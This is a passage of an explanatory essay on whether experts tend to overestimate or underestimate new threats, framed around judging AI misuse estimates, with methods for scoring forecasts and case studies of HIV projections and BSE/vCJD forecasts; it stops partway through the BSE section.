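# Do experts overestimate or underestimate new threats? The record, the causes and the lessons for assessing AI misuse

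## What it means for a threat assessment to err in one direction

A threat assessment estimates how likely a hazard is and how much harm it could do. For familiar hazards, such as road accidents or seasonal influenza, assessors can use years of counts. For new ones, such as an unknown disease or a technology that criminals have only begun to try, they have to rely on analogy and a handful of early cases, and governments often have to act before anyone can check the estimates.

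Some of those numbers will be wrong, and it matters to anyone who uses them whether the errors tend to run in one direction. An estimate overshoots when it is higher than the actual outcome and undershoots when it is lower. Directional bias is a tendency to err more often, or by a larger amount, on one side than on the other.

The question has become pressing for artificial intelligence (AI) misuse, which is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, for instance to break into computer networks or develop a biological weapon. Uplift is how much access to AI improves a person's performance at such a task, compared with other resources such as the internet. The gravest kinds of misuse have no track record, so estimates of them rest on expert judgement. If experts always overestimated new threats by, say, a factor of ten, a reader could divide their estimates for AI by ten. If they always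 underestimated new threats, the reader should multiply instead. If they err in both directions about equally, neither correction helps, and the sensible response is to plan for a wider range of outcomes.

### Forecasts, ranges and worst cases

We can't call an assessment too high without knowing what kind of statement it was. A central estimate is the single value a forecaster thinks most representative, usually the median, which the outcome is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) advises against asking experts for a "best guess", because it is then unclear whether they have given the median, the mode (the most likely value) or the mean (the average of all possible values, weighted by probability).

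A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. Someone who gives a 95% interval of 200 to 5,000 deaths thinks there is a 5% chance that the toll will fall outside that range.

A reasonable worst case is a severe but plausible scenario that planners use to decide how much to prepare for. The British government bases its National Risk Register on such scenarios. In guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), it asks departments for a "challenging yet plausible manifestation of the risk". Under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, departments separately rate the chance that the worst case itself will occur, within five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for malicious acts.

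A conditional scenario describes what would happen if certain assumptions held, such as how many people would die if a virus spread at a given rate and nobody changed their behaviour. It isn't a prediction that the assumptions will hold, so if they don't, the outcome can't show whether the scenario was right.

### Measuring an error

Harm from new threats can range over many powers of ten, which makes ordinary subtraction a poor way to compare forecast with outcome. A better measure is the logarithm of their ratio:

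error = log₁₀(forecast ÷ outcome)

On the log ratio, an exact forecast scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores +1, and one that is ten times too low scores −1. Percentage errors lack this symmetry. If 1,000 people die, a forecast of 10,000 is off by 900%, while a forecast of 100 is off by only 90%, and a forecast that is too low can never be off by more than 100%. *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection* (Tofallis, 2015) showed that choosing forecasting methods by their average percentage error therefore systematically favors methods whose predictions are too low, a bias the log ratio avoids.

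Epidemics grow by multiplication, which is another reason to use logarithms. Suppose one modeller overestimates a disease's daily growth rate by five percentage points and another underestimates it by the same amount. After 30 days, the first forecast is about 4.5 times too high and the second about 4.5 times too low, but the low forecast's error, counted in cases, is less than a quarter the size of the high one's. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) derives this imbalance in general form and recommends scoring forecasts on the log scale as well as the usual one.

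The ratio is undefined when the outcome is zero, as with an attack that never came. Bosse and colleagues add one to both numbers before taking logs. The error then has the right sign, but its size depends on the number added, which is arbitrary. A forecast of 1,000 deaths when none occurred scores +3 if the analyst adds one, and +4 if the analyst adds a tenth.

The median of the log errors is a safer summary of many forecasts than an average. A Los Alamos National Laboratory report on space-weather models, *Alternatives to accuracy and bias metrics based on percentage errors*, recommends the median log ratio as a measure of bias. Using a median is important for expert forecasts because their average error can be unstable. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) computed the average percentage error over larger and larger sets of forecasts, from a total of 10,189 with known outcomes, and the average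 never settled because enormous misses kept turning up.

### Four traps in scoring old assessments

The most common mistake is to treat an upper bound as a forecast. If an expert gives a 95% interval of 100 to 100,000 deaths and 300 people die, the expert was right, but a newspaper that printed "up to 100,000" will seem to have exaggerated wildly. People also treat worst-case scenarios as forecasts, although the Cabinet Office writes that its scenarios are "not a prediction of what is most likely to happen". The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes a pandemic in which half the population falls ill, and puts the likelihood at 5–25%. If that rating is correct, the scenario has a 75–95% chance of not occurring in the five years the rating covers. A critic who scored the 50% figure as a prediction would therefore usually record an overestimate, even though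 the assessment was correct.

Some warnings also look wrong because they prompted action that prevented the predicted harm. These are self-defeating forecasts. Reassurance can defeat itself too, if people drop their precautions and the harm increases. Scoring such forecasts fairly requires an estimate of what would have happened without the response, which usually comes from a model and sometimes from the same experts whose forecast is in question. Because anyone whose warning did not come true can claim that it prevented the harm, the claim deserves weight only where there is evidence that people acted in time and that this kind of action reduces the harm.

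The outcome against which a forecast is judged is often another estimate. Epidemiologists infer many infections and deaths from partial counts, and revise them for years. If two credible estimates of an epidemic's deaths differ by a factor of three, a forecast that is double one of them is not clearly an overestimate. *Refining Epidemiological Forecasts with Simple Scoring Rules* (2021) notes that simple scoring rules cannot assess forecasts of an epidemic's reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, because nobody observes it directly. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) adds that in studies of risk judgement, researchers choose the "correct" answers and may share the assumptions of the experts they are testing. Stated margins of error can be too narrow even in physics. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt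 and Shlyakhter, 1999) cites a history of measurements of constants such as the speed of light, in which 10–40% of new results fell so far from the old value that the stated margins of error allowed for only 2%.

The choice of cases can also bias the answer. People remember the plague that never arrived and the disaster that officials dismissed, but forget the many assessments that were roughly right. Whether experts seem to overestimate or underestimate threats then depends on whether a writer collects false alarms or ignored warnings. A writer can avoid this bias by choosing hazards by a rule that doesn't depend on how they turned out, such as including every entry in an old register. This is hard to do for catastrophes. Rae and Alexander note that major accidents are too rare for past statistics to be a good guide to the risk.

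### An honest forecaster who is usually too high

A forecaster can avoid all four traps, have no bias whatever, and still overshoot most of the time. Take an invented hazard with a 10% chance of killing 100,000 people and a 90% chance of killing 100. The expected toll is the average weighted by probability:

0.1 × 100,000 + 0.9 × 100 = 10,090

If a hazard has a nine in ten chance of killing 100 people and a one in ten chance of killing 100,000, the expected toll is 10,090 deaths. A forecaster who knows these odds and reports that figure will be about a hundred times too high nine times in ten, and about ten times too low the tenth time. Over ten such hazards, one of them severe, the forecasts add up to 100,900 deaths, which is exactly the number that occur.

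The same odds can support other honest estimates, depending on the penalty for error. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018) explains that the best number to report is the mean if the penalty is the square of the error, and the median if it is the absolute size of the error. Tofallis proved that a model fitted by minimizing squared log errors predicts the geometric mean, which is the average taken on the log scale.

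| Number reported | If 100 die (90% chance) | If 100,000 die (10% chance) | Average log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean: 10,090 | 101 times too high | 10 times too low | +1.70 |
| Geometric mean: 200 | 2 times too high | 500 times too low | 0 |
| Median: 100 | exact | 1,000 times too low | −0.30 |

A positive average log error is evidence of bias only if the forecaster meant to give something like a median. If the forecast was an expected toll, the error may reflect only a lopsided risk. Hammitt and Shlyakhter cite a real case in which the finding of bias depends on the number chosen. Industrial hygienists estimated the mean and 90th percentile of chemical workers' exposure about right but substantially overstated the median.

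A track record of false alarms is rarely enough to show that a forecaster is biased. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten hazards a 10% chance of a severe outcome, and all ten turn out mild. The forecaster seems to have overestimated the danger every time, but such a run has a 35% chance even if the odds were right. It would take 29 mild outcomes in a row to bring that chance below 5%, and there have not been 29 comparable new threats. If the forecaster was biased and the true chance was only 1%, ten mild outcomes in a row would be 90% likely, so the run favours bias over accuracy by only 2.6 to 1.

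Stated probabilities are much more useful evidence. If experts give whole distributions, an analyst can pool many questions and check whether events rated at 10% happen about one time in ten, and whether outcomes land above the stated medians about half the time. An unbiased forecaster passes both tests even when the risks are lopsided. Based on data on expert errors, *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) also recommends that analysts collect and combine probability distributions rather than point estimates. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) recommends "proper" scoring rules, which give forecasters no incentive to report anything other than what they expect.

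### Overconfidence

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Rae and Alexander give the example of someone estimating the number of marbles in a jar, who says that 90% of the time the true number will lie between 240 and 260. If statements of this type prove correct less than 90% of the time, the person is overconfident. Overconfidence in this sense means that the intervals are too narrow, which can happen even when the estimates are unbiased. Widening the intervals corrects overconfidence, whereas correcting bias requires moving the estimate up or down.

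There is extensive evidence that experts' intervals are too narrow. In the typical results summarised by Hammitt and Shlyakhter, for experts and lay people alike, 20–45% of true values fell outside ranges that should have missed 2%, and 55–75% fell outside ranges that should have missed half. Cooke and colleagues found that about three-quarters of 530 experts who gave probabilities for quantities in their own fields failed a standard test, meaning that if their probabilities were sound, there was less than a 5% chance of a record as poor as theirs. The panels listed in an earlier version of the study, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, include ones on terrorism, political violence and the doses at which bioterror agents cause harm. However, the test counts how often the truth lands in each part of an expert's distribution, so experts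 can also fail it because their medians are too high or too low.

Experience does not reliably correct overconfidence. In *Learning to be overprecise*, Merkle and Schreiber (2024) studied more than 40,000 interval forecasts by financial professionals over 20 years. The forecasters widened their ranges after a miss and narrowed them after a hit, but never by enough, and as a group they were no better calibrated at the end. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reported a study of 16,559 economic forecasts in which forecasters were 53% confident but correct 23% of the time.

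Other groups judge their own uncertainty well. Hammitt and Shlyakhter point to weather forecasters, who predict similar events repeatedly and soon learn the result. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, found overconfidence of just 3% across a three-year tournament, and 1% among trained people who worked in teams. Calibration also seems to depend on how far ahead people forecast. The economist Marco Del Negro examined professional forecasts from 1982 to 2022, according to Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024). The resulting post on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, reports that forecasters' stated uncertainty matched their actual errors up to a year ahead but not beyond. Assessors of a new threat usually look further ahead than that and get little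 feedback, so their ranges are probably too narrow, whether their central estimates are too high or too low.

Analysts can measure whether forecasts err in one direction separately from whether their ranges are too narrow. Bosse and colleagues explain that the weighted interval score, a standard measure for epidemic forecasts, can be split into separate parts for spread, overprediction and underprediction. Cooke's 2025 study counted how often each expert's median lay above the true value and how often the truth fell outside the expert's 90% range. Experts on the same panel tended to place their medians on the same side of the truth, but were much less alike in whether their ranges contained it. The average correlation between panel members, in where the truth fell within their distributions, was 0.39. With that correlation, eleven experts provide roughly as much information as two independent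 ones, so a whole panel overshooting on one disease is little more evidence of bias than two independent forecasters doing so.

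## HIV projections compared with later counts

Many forecasts of the spread of HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, had dates attached, and epidemiologists have spent four decades refining the counts needed to check them. American forecasters mostly overestimated the epidemic. The World Health Organization (WHO) greatly overestimated it in 1987 and later underestimated it, though by much less than United Nations (UN) officials believed in 2000.

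### What officials expected before 1986

In June 1981, doctors in Los Angeles reported the first cases of AIDS, in five young gay men. A month later James Curran, who led the investigation at the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC), told the New York Times that there was no apparent danger to people who weren't gay. His evidence was that nobody had yet reported a case in a woman or outside the gay community. Within eighteen months the CDC had published reports of AIDS in people with haemophilia, in an infant who had received a blood transfusion, and in women whose male partners had the disease.

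Some scientists instead overestimated how easily AIDS could spread. In May 1983 Anthony Fauci, then a researcher at the National Institutes of Health, raised the possibility in the Journal of the American Medical Association that routine close contact within a household could spread AIDS. Later studies of patients' families found that it did not.

The largest early miss was in Africa. *Global AIDS Situation and Projections to the Year 2000*, Khodakevich's condensed version of work by WHO researchers, dates the start of extensive spread in sub-Saharan Africa to the mid-to-late 1970s, about when it began in North America, but in Africa HIV spread mainly through heterosexual sex. Hardly anyone was counting AIDS cases there, and many countries began to report them only in 1986 or 1987. When doctors searched Kinshasa's hospitals in 1983, they found dozens of patients within weeks, about as many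 women as men. By mid-1988 WHO assumed that 2.5 million people had HIV in sub-Saharan Africa and parts of the Caribbean, as many as in North America, Western Europe, Australasia and most of Latin America combined.

### The American projections for 1991

In June 1986 the US Public Health Service invited 85 experts to the Coolfont conference centre in West Virginia to revise its AIDS plan. The meeting's best-known projection, 270,000 cumulative American cases by the end of 1991, came from the CDC. Morgan and Curran, in *Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome*, described the method and projected that new cases per year would rise from 15,800 in 1986 to 74,000 in 1991.

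States had reported 206,392 cases by 31 December 1991, according to CDC's *The Second 100,000 Cases of Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome*. The projection was therefore 31% too high, or +0.12 on the log scale. The yearly projections of deaths add up to about 179,000, which is 34% more than the 133,232 reported.

These comparisons are slightly inexact. Morgan and Curran projected cases by date of diagnosis, and reports arrive late. If late reports eventually added a tenth to the 1991 count, the overshoot in cases would shrink to 19%. But CDC widened its definition of AIDS in September 1987, so the final count includes some patients who were outside the scope of the 1986 forecast.

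The cumulative total also makes the forecast look more accurate than it was, because it includes some 25,000 people whom doctors had already diagnosed by April 1986. The rate of new cases at the end of the period is a stricter test. CDC (1991) had counted 179,136 cases by the end of May 1991, so about 27,000 more were added in the next seven months, a rate of roughly 47,000 a year. The projection for 1991 was 58% higher than that rate. Still, Morgan and Curran had given 68% bounds of 46,000 to 92,000 for that year, and the observed rate was just above the lower bound.

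Morgan and Curran had expected their figures to prove too low, because about 10% of diagnosed cases never reached CDC and at least another 10% of patients were seriously ill with HIV but did not meet the definition of AIDS. Anthony Pascal of RAND, an American research organisation, also thought the official projection was too low. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that he thought 400,000 cases were more likely and that the figure could reach 750,000. Those numbers were 1.9 and 3.6 times the eventual count.

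### Extrapolation and back-calculation

Most of these forecasts used one of two methods. One is extrapolation, which extends the curve of past cases. Morgan and Curran, for example, corrected the monthly counts for late reports, fitted a quadratic curve to the transformed counts, and extended it to 1991.

Back-calculation works through infections instead. People develop AIDS years after they catch HIV, so a forecaster can use today's cases to estimate how many people caught the virus in the past. If f(k) is the share of infected people who fall ill k years after infection, then

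cases in year t = Σ [infections in year s × f(t − s)]

where the sum runs over all earlier years s. A forecaster who has the case counts and a good estimate of f can solve for the infections, then run the equation forward to get future cases.

An invented disease makes 20% of infected people ill after one year, 30% after two and 50% after three. It begins to spread in year 1, and doctors count 20 cases in year 2, 70 in year 3 and 190 in year 4.

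1. The 20 cases in year 2 are 20% of the people infected in year 1, so 100 people caught the disease that year.
2. Those 100 people account for 30 of the cases in year 3. The other 40 are 20% of the people infected in year 2, so there were 200 of them.
3. In year 4, people infected in year 1 account for 50 cases and people infected in year 2 for 60. The remaining 80 imply 400 infections in year 3.
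4. In year 5, people infected in years 2 and 3 will add 100 and 120 cases, or 220 in all. People infected in year 4 will add more.

Nobody infected in year 4 has fallen ill yet, so the case counts contain no information about that year's infections and the forecaster has to assume a number. If infections keep doubling, they reach 800, and the forecast for year 5 is 380 cases. Extrapolating the case counts happens to give the same forecast, because cases rose by 50 and then by 120, so on a quadratic curve they rise by 190 next. But if people changed their behaviour and only 200 caught the disease in year 4, the true count in year 5 will be 260, and both forecasts will be 46% too high.

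HIV forecasters had to wait years for new infections to show up as AIDS cases. WHO's researchers put the median time from infection to AIDS at about ten years. According to Khodakevich's summary of their work, more than 90% of the AIDS cases they expected over the next four to five years would occur even if all transmission had stopped after 1989.

Bloom and Glied (1992), in *Projecting the Number of New AIDS Cases in the U.S.*, found that both projection methods they examined had tended to predict too many cases, often by sizeable amounts, especially among gay and bisexual men and users of blood products. They traced the errors mainly to a considerable drop in new infections among gay men that began between 1983 and 1985. They found no evidence that AZT, the first drug against HIV, was responsible. Their own method, which used direct information on infection rates, projected 22,000 fewer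 new cases for 1995 than extrapolation did, a difference of 36%.

A breakdown of the 1986 projection supports this explanation. The observed figures below are rough because they come from applying the mix of cases that states reported between September 1989 and November 1991 to the rate of 47,000 a year.

| Group | Projected new cases, 1991 | Observed yearly rate, late 1991 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
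| Gay and bisexual men who did not inject drugs | 45,000 | 26,000 | 1.7 |
| Heterosexual people who injected drugs | 12,000 | 11,000 | 1.1 |
| People infected through heterosexual contact | 3,700 | 3,300 | 1.1 |
| All cases | 74,000 | 47,000 | 1.6 |

Gay and bisexual men who did not inject drugs account for about 19,000 of the 27,000 excess cases. The forecast was nearly right for the other two groups, but it got the racial proportions badly wrong. Morgan and Curran projected that black Americans would make up 21% of adult cases in 1991, down from about 24%, but they made up 31% of the second 100,000 cases. An official who used the forecast to allocate services would have given black patients too small a share, even though the projected national total was too high.

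The 1986 warning does not explain the overshoot either, because infections among gay men had begun to fall one to three years before the Coolfont meeting. Earlier warnings may well have contributed to that fall. Morgan and Curran reasoned that new prevention efforts would have little effect on case numbers before 1990, because most future patients already had the virus. They were right about new efforts, but they accounted for the effects of earlier prevention only among people with haemophilia and transfusion recipients, whom blood screening had protected since 1985.

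### The GAO's correction

In September 1987 three House subcommittee chairmen, worried by how widely the forecasts varied, asked Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), to assess them. GAO (1989) reviewed 13 national forecasts for the end of 1991. Their best estimates ranged from 120,000 to 400,000 cases, with most near 250,000. The lowest and highest bounds were 84,000 and 750,000, but their forecasters told GAO that they had never meant them as plausible forecasts. The upper bound was Pascal's, and RAND now described his case numbers as only a step towards estimating costs.

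GAO concluded that the forecasts understated the epidemic. It estimated that the data behind them captured only about two-thirds of AIDS cases and other fatal HIV illnesses, which required an upward adjustment of 50%, whereas CDC's latest forecast had added 19%. GAO also objected that some forecasters had assumed too short a delay between infection and AIDS, which lowers the result of a back-calculation. With the invented disease, a forecaster who wrongly believes that 40% fall ill after one year, 40% after two and 20% after three would infer 500 infections from the same case counts instead of 700, and would forecast 155 cases in year 5 among people already infected instead of 220.

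After adjustments, GAO proposed a realistic range of 300,000 to 480,000. The official count was far lower, at 206,392, but GAO's range also included fatal HIV illness that the official definition left out. If the count captured two-thirds of all fatal HIV illness, the true total was about 310,000. Allowing for the wider definition of 1987, which included some of the illness previously left out, lowers that estimate to about 284,000. The true total was therefore close to the bottom of GAO's range, but it is hard to tell whether it was just above or just below it.

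The review's criticisms of the data were sound, but its range predicted the official count less accurately than many of the forecasts it corrected. GAO built the range by discarding forecasts with dubious assumptions and adjusting the rest for flaws in the data. Most of those flaws hid cases, so the adjustments raised the forecasts. Accounting for the drop in infections would have lowered them, but the drop was a change in the epidemic that a search for missing cases would not have revealed. The agency that ran Medicare had made a cruder version of the same correction in 1987, when it added 20% to CDC's forecast of 270,000 for undercounting to get about 325,000.

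### The world projections

Developing countries had too few reliable AIDS counts for back-calculation, as *Modelling HIV/AIDS epidemics in sub-Saharan Africa using seroprevalence data from antenatal clinics* explains. WHO's model, later packaged as a program called Epimodel, started instead from an estimate of how many people had HIV in one reference year. It combined this estimate with assumptions about when the epidemic had begun and how fast infected people fell ill.

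In 1987 WHO put the number of people with HIV at 5 million to 10 million and warned that 50 million to 100 million might have it by 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times' *50-100 Million May Have AIDS Virus by 1991*. WHO urged caution about its projections and offered some of them as planning assumptions, so this one is perhaps closer to a scenario than to a forecast. But WHO also said that the figure might prove conservative if AIDS spread through South America and Asia. When 1991 came, its own estimate was 8 million to 10 million adults and 1 million children. The 1987 figure was therefore roughly five to ten times too high. Its upper end exceeds the number of people who have caught HIV in the whole history of the epidemic, which UNAIDS's *Global HIV statistics* (2026) puts at 92.0 million up to 2025. (UNAIDS is the UN's joint programme on HIV and AIDS.)

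WHO's next projection was much lower. Its researchers ran a Delphi survey, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see the group's results and then answer again. They told the participants to assume that 5.1 million people had HIV in mid-1988. The average projection for mid-2000 was 18.3 million without coordinated prevention (standard deviation 7.4 million) and 12.2 million with it.

In 1991 WHO projected that 40 million people would have caught HIV by 2000, including those who would have died by then (Los Angeles Times, *Speaking Of*, 1991). Many experts thought this was too low. June Osborn, who chaired the American National Commission on AIDS, called WHO's projected range of 30 million to 40 million conservative (Los Angeles Times, 1992). A few months later a coalition based at Harvard University projected 38 million to 110 million infected adults and more than 10 million infected children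 (Los Angeles Times, *New Study Boosts Forecasts of AIDS Infection*).

At the end of 2000, UNAIDS and WHO estimated that 36.1 million people were living with HIV, more than 50% above the 1991 projection, according to the UN's *Global Spread Of HIV/AIDS Epidemic* (2000). The critics seemed to be right, and Peter Piot, who directed UNAIDS, said that experts had "heavily underestimated" the epidemic. In Health24's *Researchers stunned by rapid HIV spread*, he added that one of their mistakes was expecting a peak several years earlier. UNAIDS now dates the peak in new infections to 1994, although the number of people living with HIV is still rising.

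### How the outcome changed

The 36.1 million was itself an estimate, and it was too high. UNAIDS made its largest correction in 2007, when it estimated that 33.2 million people were living with HIV, down from 39.5 million the year before. The drop came from new methods rather than a shrinking epidemic. aidsmap's *UNAIDS reduces estimate of global HIV prevalence to 33 million* reported that these methods gave 32.7 million for 2006, a correction of 6.8 million, or 17%. India and five African countries accounted for 70% of the correction. UNAIDS also raised its assumption about how long people survive without treatment from nine years to eleven, which lowered its estimates of new infections and deaths.

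Earlier estimates relied heavily on tests of pregnant women at antenatal clinics. These women were all sexually active, and the clinics were more often in towns, so HIV was usually more common among the women tested than among adults in general. Surveys that tested people in a random sample of households gave lower figures. Mahy, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Producing HIV estimates*, attribute the largest shift to the systematic use of such surveys from 2007. They write that the first global estimates came from small studies that did not represent the places analysts applied them to. The estimated number of people living with HIV in 2001 fell from 40 million at the time to 30 million in the 2016 models.

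The most recent UNAIDS estimate, in *Global HIV statistics* (2025), is that 27.9 million people were living with HIV in 2000, with a range of 25.3 million to 31.1 million. UNAIDS is still revising the estimate, which was 27.2 million a year earlier (UNAIDS, 2024). If 36.1 million was 50% above the 1991 projection, that projection was about 24 million. The 2025 estimate is only about 16% above that, or between 5% and 29% above it across UNAIDS's range.

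WHO's projection that 40 million people would have been infected by 2000 was also well below the count published at the time, but it is close to what current UNAIDS estimates imply. California Healthline's *UNAIDS/WHO Releases World AIDS Epidemic Update* gives 21.8 million deaths by 2000. Adding the 36.1 million people then living with HIV makes 57.9 million infections, 45% more than WHO had projected. UNAIDS now estimates that 91.4 million people had caught HIV by the end of 2024. Interpolating between the years in its table puts about 48.5 million of those infections after 2000, leaving about 43 million by then. A similar calculation from deaths gives about 41 million.

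| WHO projection for 2000 | Projected (millions) | Outcome as estimated in 2000 | Log error | Outcome on 2025 figures | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made in 1990: people with HIV | 18.3 | 36.1 | −0.30 | 27.9 | −0.18 |
| Made in 1991: people living with HIV | about 24 | 36.1 | −0.18 | 27.9 | −0.06 |
| Made in 1991: people ever infected | 40 | 57.9 | −0.16 | 41–43 | −0.01 to −0.03 |

WHO's 1991 projections now look good. Even the Harvard coalition's lowest total, 48 million adults and children, was too high. The Delphi projection was still too low, as the outcome was about 50% higher, but much of the error may have come from its starting point. WHO believed that between 5 million and 10 million people had HIV in 1988, and gave its experts a figure at the bottom of that range. Its researchers acknowledged that this might make the projections too low. If the experts had started from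 7.5 million and expected the same proportional growth, they would have projected about 27 million. If they had started from 10 million, they would have projected 36 million, which would have been too high.

The range of projections for a single country could also include the later estimate. *Comparison of Projected and Actual Outcomes of the HIV/AIDS Epidemic in Malawi* checks scenarios from the early 1990s, in which between 10.1% and 18.75% of people over 15 would have HIV in 2000. The later official estimate was equivalent to about 11.8%.

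### The charge of inflation

The epidemiologist James Chin ran WHO's AIDS forecasting until 1992 and was first author on the 1990 projections. In his 2007 book, *The AIDS Pandemic*, he accused UNAIDS and AIDS campaigners of exaggerating both the number of people with HIV and the risk of large heterosexual epidemics outside sub-Saharan Africa. He argued that they did this to keep up public concern and funding.

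UNAIDS attributed the 2007 cut in its HIV estimates to "improved and expanded epidemiological data" and a better understanding of the disease, aidsmap reported. Its officials added that the lower figures did not change the need for more money. Mahy and colleagues, several of whom worked for UNAIDS, later defended the early estimates as the best available at the time, but acknowledged that the estimates had informed global advocacy campaigns.

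Chin was right that the numbers were too high. UNAIDS later corrected its 2006 estimate to 32.7 million, below the entire range of 34.1 million to 47.1 million it had published that year. Chin's explanation is harder to support. Data from unrepresentative clinics would have produced an overestimate even if nobody had wanted one, and UNAIDS cut its estimate when it added better surveys to its models. Officials who needed large numbers may still have been slow to question the ones they had. Testing for that would require evidence of how UNAIDS treated data suggesting higher totals and data suggesting lower ones, which the published estimates don't provide.

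## BSE and its human form: from reassurance to feared mass deaths

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease of cattle that British government vets first identified in 1986. The cause is a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold in the same way. Farmers unknowingly spread the disease through feed that contained the remains of other cattle. It is now rare, but cases still occur. FarmingUK's *Investigators unable to trace source of Scottish BSE case* (2026) reported that, after months of enquiries, investigators did not know how a cow on a Scottish beef farm had caught it.

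Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD) is the human form of BSE and is always fatal. People caught it by eating infected beef or, in three British cases, from blood transfusions. By 10 February 2025 the National CJD Research & Surveillance Unit (2025) had counted 178 deaths in the UK and knew of no living patients. *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK* (Roberts, Riley and colleagues, 2025) reports no British case since a patient who died in 2016. Because the total has barely changed in a decade, forecasts of vCJD are easier to score than those of HIV. British officials underestimated the danger until 1996, and afterwards scientists and ministers warned of epidemics hundreds of times larger than the one that occurred.

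### Southwood and the safety of beef

In 1988 the government asked a working party of four scientists, chaired by the Oxford zoologist Sir Richard Southwood, what BSE meant for human health. Their report, in February 1989, called it "most unlikely that BSE will have any implications for human health". They relied mainly on an analogy with scrapie, a similar disease that sheep have had for more than two centuries without any sign that it harms people. Most scientists then assumed that BSE was scrapie in a new host, so it was reasonable to guess that it would probably be just as harmless, but nobody had tested this.

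The working party warned that if its judgement was wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious". It added that because such diseases take so long to appear in people, it might be a decade or more before anyone could give complete reassurance. It also advised manufacturers to keep certain cattle organs out of baby food.

The working party's numerical forecast for cattle was also too low. It expected 17,000 to 20,000 cases of BSE in all, but vets eventually confirmed more than 180,000 in the UK, so the forecast was about ten times too low, or −1 on the log scale. Far more cattle were already incubating the disease than the working party supposed, and contaminated feed kept reaching farms after the government banned it in July 1988.

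In May 1990 a pet cat died of a spongiform encephalopathy. Scrapie had never been known to infect cats, so the death weakened the reassurance, which rested on an analogy with scrapie. The chief medical officer responded that everyone could eat beef safely, and the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a burger in front of the cameras. Officials and ministers kept citing Southwood's conclusion without its caveats. On 20 March 1996 the health secretary announced that ten people had a new disease, probably caught from cattle.

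In October 2000, a public inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips concluded that the government had not lied. The Independent's *Portrait of a nation fed a diet of reassurances* quotes its finding that the vast majority of those involved "believed, subjectively, that [BSE] was not a threat to human health". Because they believed this, officials worried more about public panic than about the disease, and they treated a provisional opinion as established science. The inquiry called the campaign of reassurance a mistake, but it did not find that the Ministry of Agriculture, which both promoted and regulated farming, had knowingly put beef sales ahead of people's lives.

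On that account, the officials made an error of judgement as well as communication. A low probability can be a fair estimate even when the event happens, so the emergence of one human disease can't show that "most unlikely" was wrong in 1989. The officials' failure to revise the estimate after the cat died is harder to defend.

The reassurance may also have contributed to deaths. In 1989 the government banned the riskiest cattle organs from human food, but it did not tell the people enforcing the ban that human lives might depend on it. In *Rational Assessment of Risk Predictions*, their 2002 evidence to the House of Lords, Newby and Thomas calculated that the ban was only about 66% effective in the early to mid 1990s and that strict enforcement might have prevented about 100 deaths. Their figure of 100 is probably too high, because it rests on their estimate that people died about seven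 years after infection. Later studies put the delay at twelve years or more, which means that most victims were infected before the ban began.

### Why a few early deaths fit almost any epidemic

After March 1996 everyone wanted to know how many people would die. Roy Anderson, whose research group produced the best-known projections, later told Prospect magazine that his team had lacked two basic facts: how infectious the beef was and how long the disease took to appear. The number of deaths at any date depends on both:

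deaths so far = people exposed × chance of infection × share of infected people who have died so far

Epidemiologists could estimate how many people had eaten infected beef and count the deaths. From these figures they could work out what share of the people exposed had died so far, but not how many had been infected. Few deaths could mean either that the beef had infected few people or that it had infected many who were not yet ill.

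Suppose 20 million people eat contaminated beef in the same year. In one scenario, it infects 1 in 100,000 of them and the disease develops fairly quickly. In the other, it infects 1 in 400 and the disease usually takes many decades to develop.

| | Small epidemic | Large epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| People infected | 200 | 50,000 |
| Deaths in years 1–10 | 50 (25% of those infected) | 50 (0.1%) |
| Deaths in years 11–15 | 100 (50%) | 100 (0.2%) |
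| Deaths in years 16–20 | 50 (25%) | 500 (1%) |
| Infected people who have not died of it by year 20 | 0 | 49,350 |

For the first fifteen years, the two epidemics cause the same number of deaths. A forecaster in year 15 who knows only these deaths has to allow for a final toll of either 200 or tens of thousands. Over the next five years, deaths halve in the small epidemic and rise fivefold in the large one, so the forecaster can then tell them apart.

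HIV forecasters had faced a milder version of this problem, because they had a fair idea of how long the virus took to cause AIDS. Nobody knew when any vCJD patient had been infected. Other human prion diseases were only a rough guide to how long vCJD took to develop, because their own incubation periods vary so much.

D'Aignaux, Cousens and Smith worked back from the known cases in *Predictability of the UK variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease epidemic* (2001) and found that the data fitted anything from a few hundred infections to several million. Even with millions of infections, their model allowed at most several thousand cases. So many infections could have produced the few cases seen so far only if the average incubation period were well beyond a human lifespan, and nearly everyone infected would then die of something else first.

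### The projections from 1996 to 2003

According to Newby and Thomas, John Pattison, who chaired the government's advisory committee on BSE, was reluctant to give estimates in 1996 but suggested that the number of victims might reach 500,000. The two critics say they told the committee in April that year that the toll would be in the hundreds at most.

Simon Cousens and colleagues at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine published the first formal projection in January 1997. Cousens told a press conference that they had "so few cases, only 14", Leff reported in BioWorld. Their scenarios ranged from 75 to 80,000 cases, depending mainly on the incubation period. The Independent reported that the true figure would probably be between 1,000 and 10,000 deaths, perhaps spread over 30 years. Peter Smith, one of the team, thought it could take up to four years to get a clear picture, but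 it took about six.

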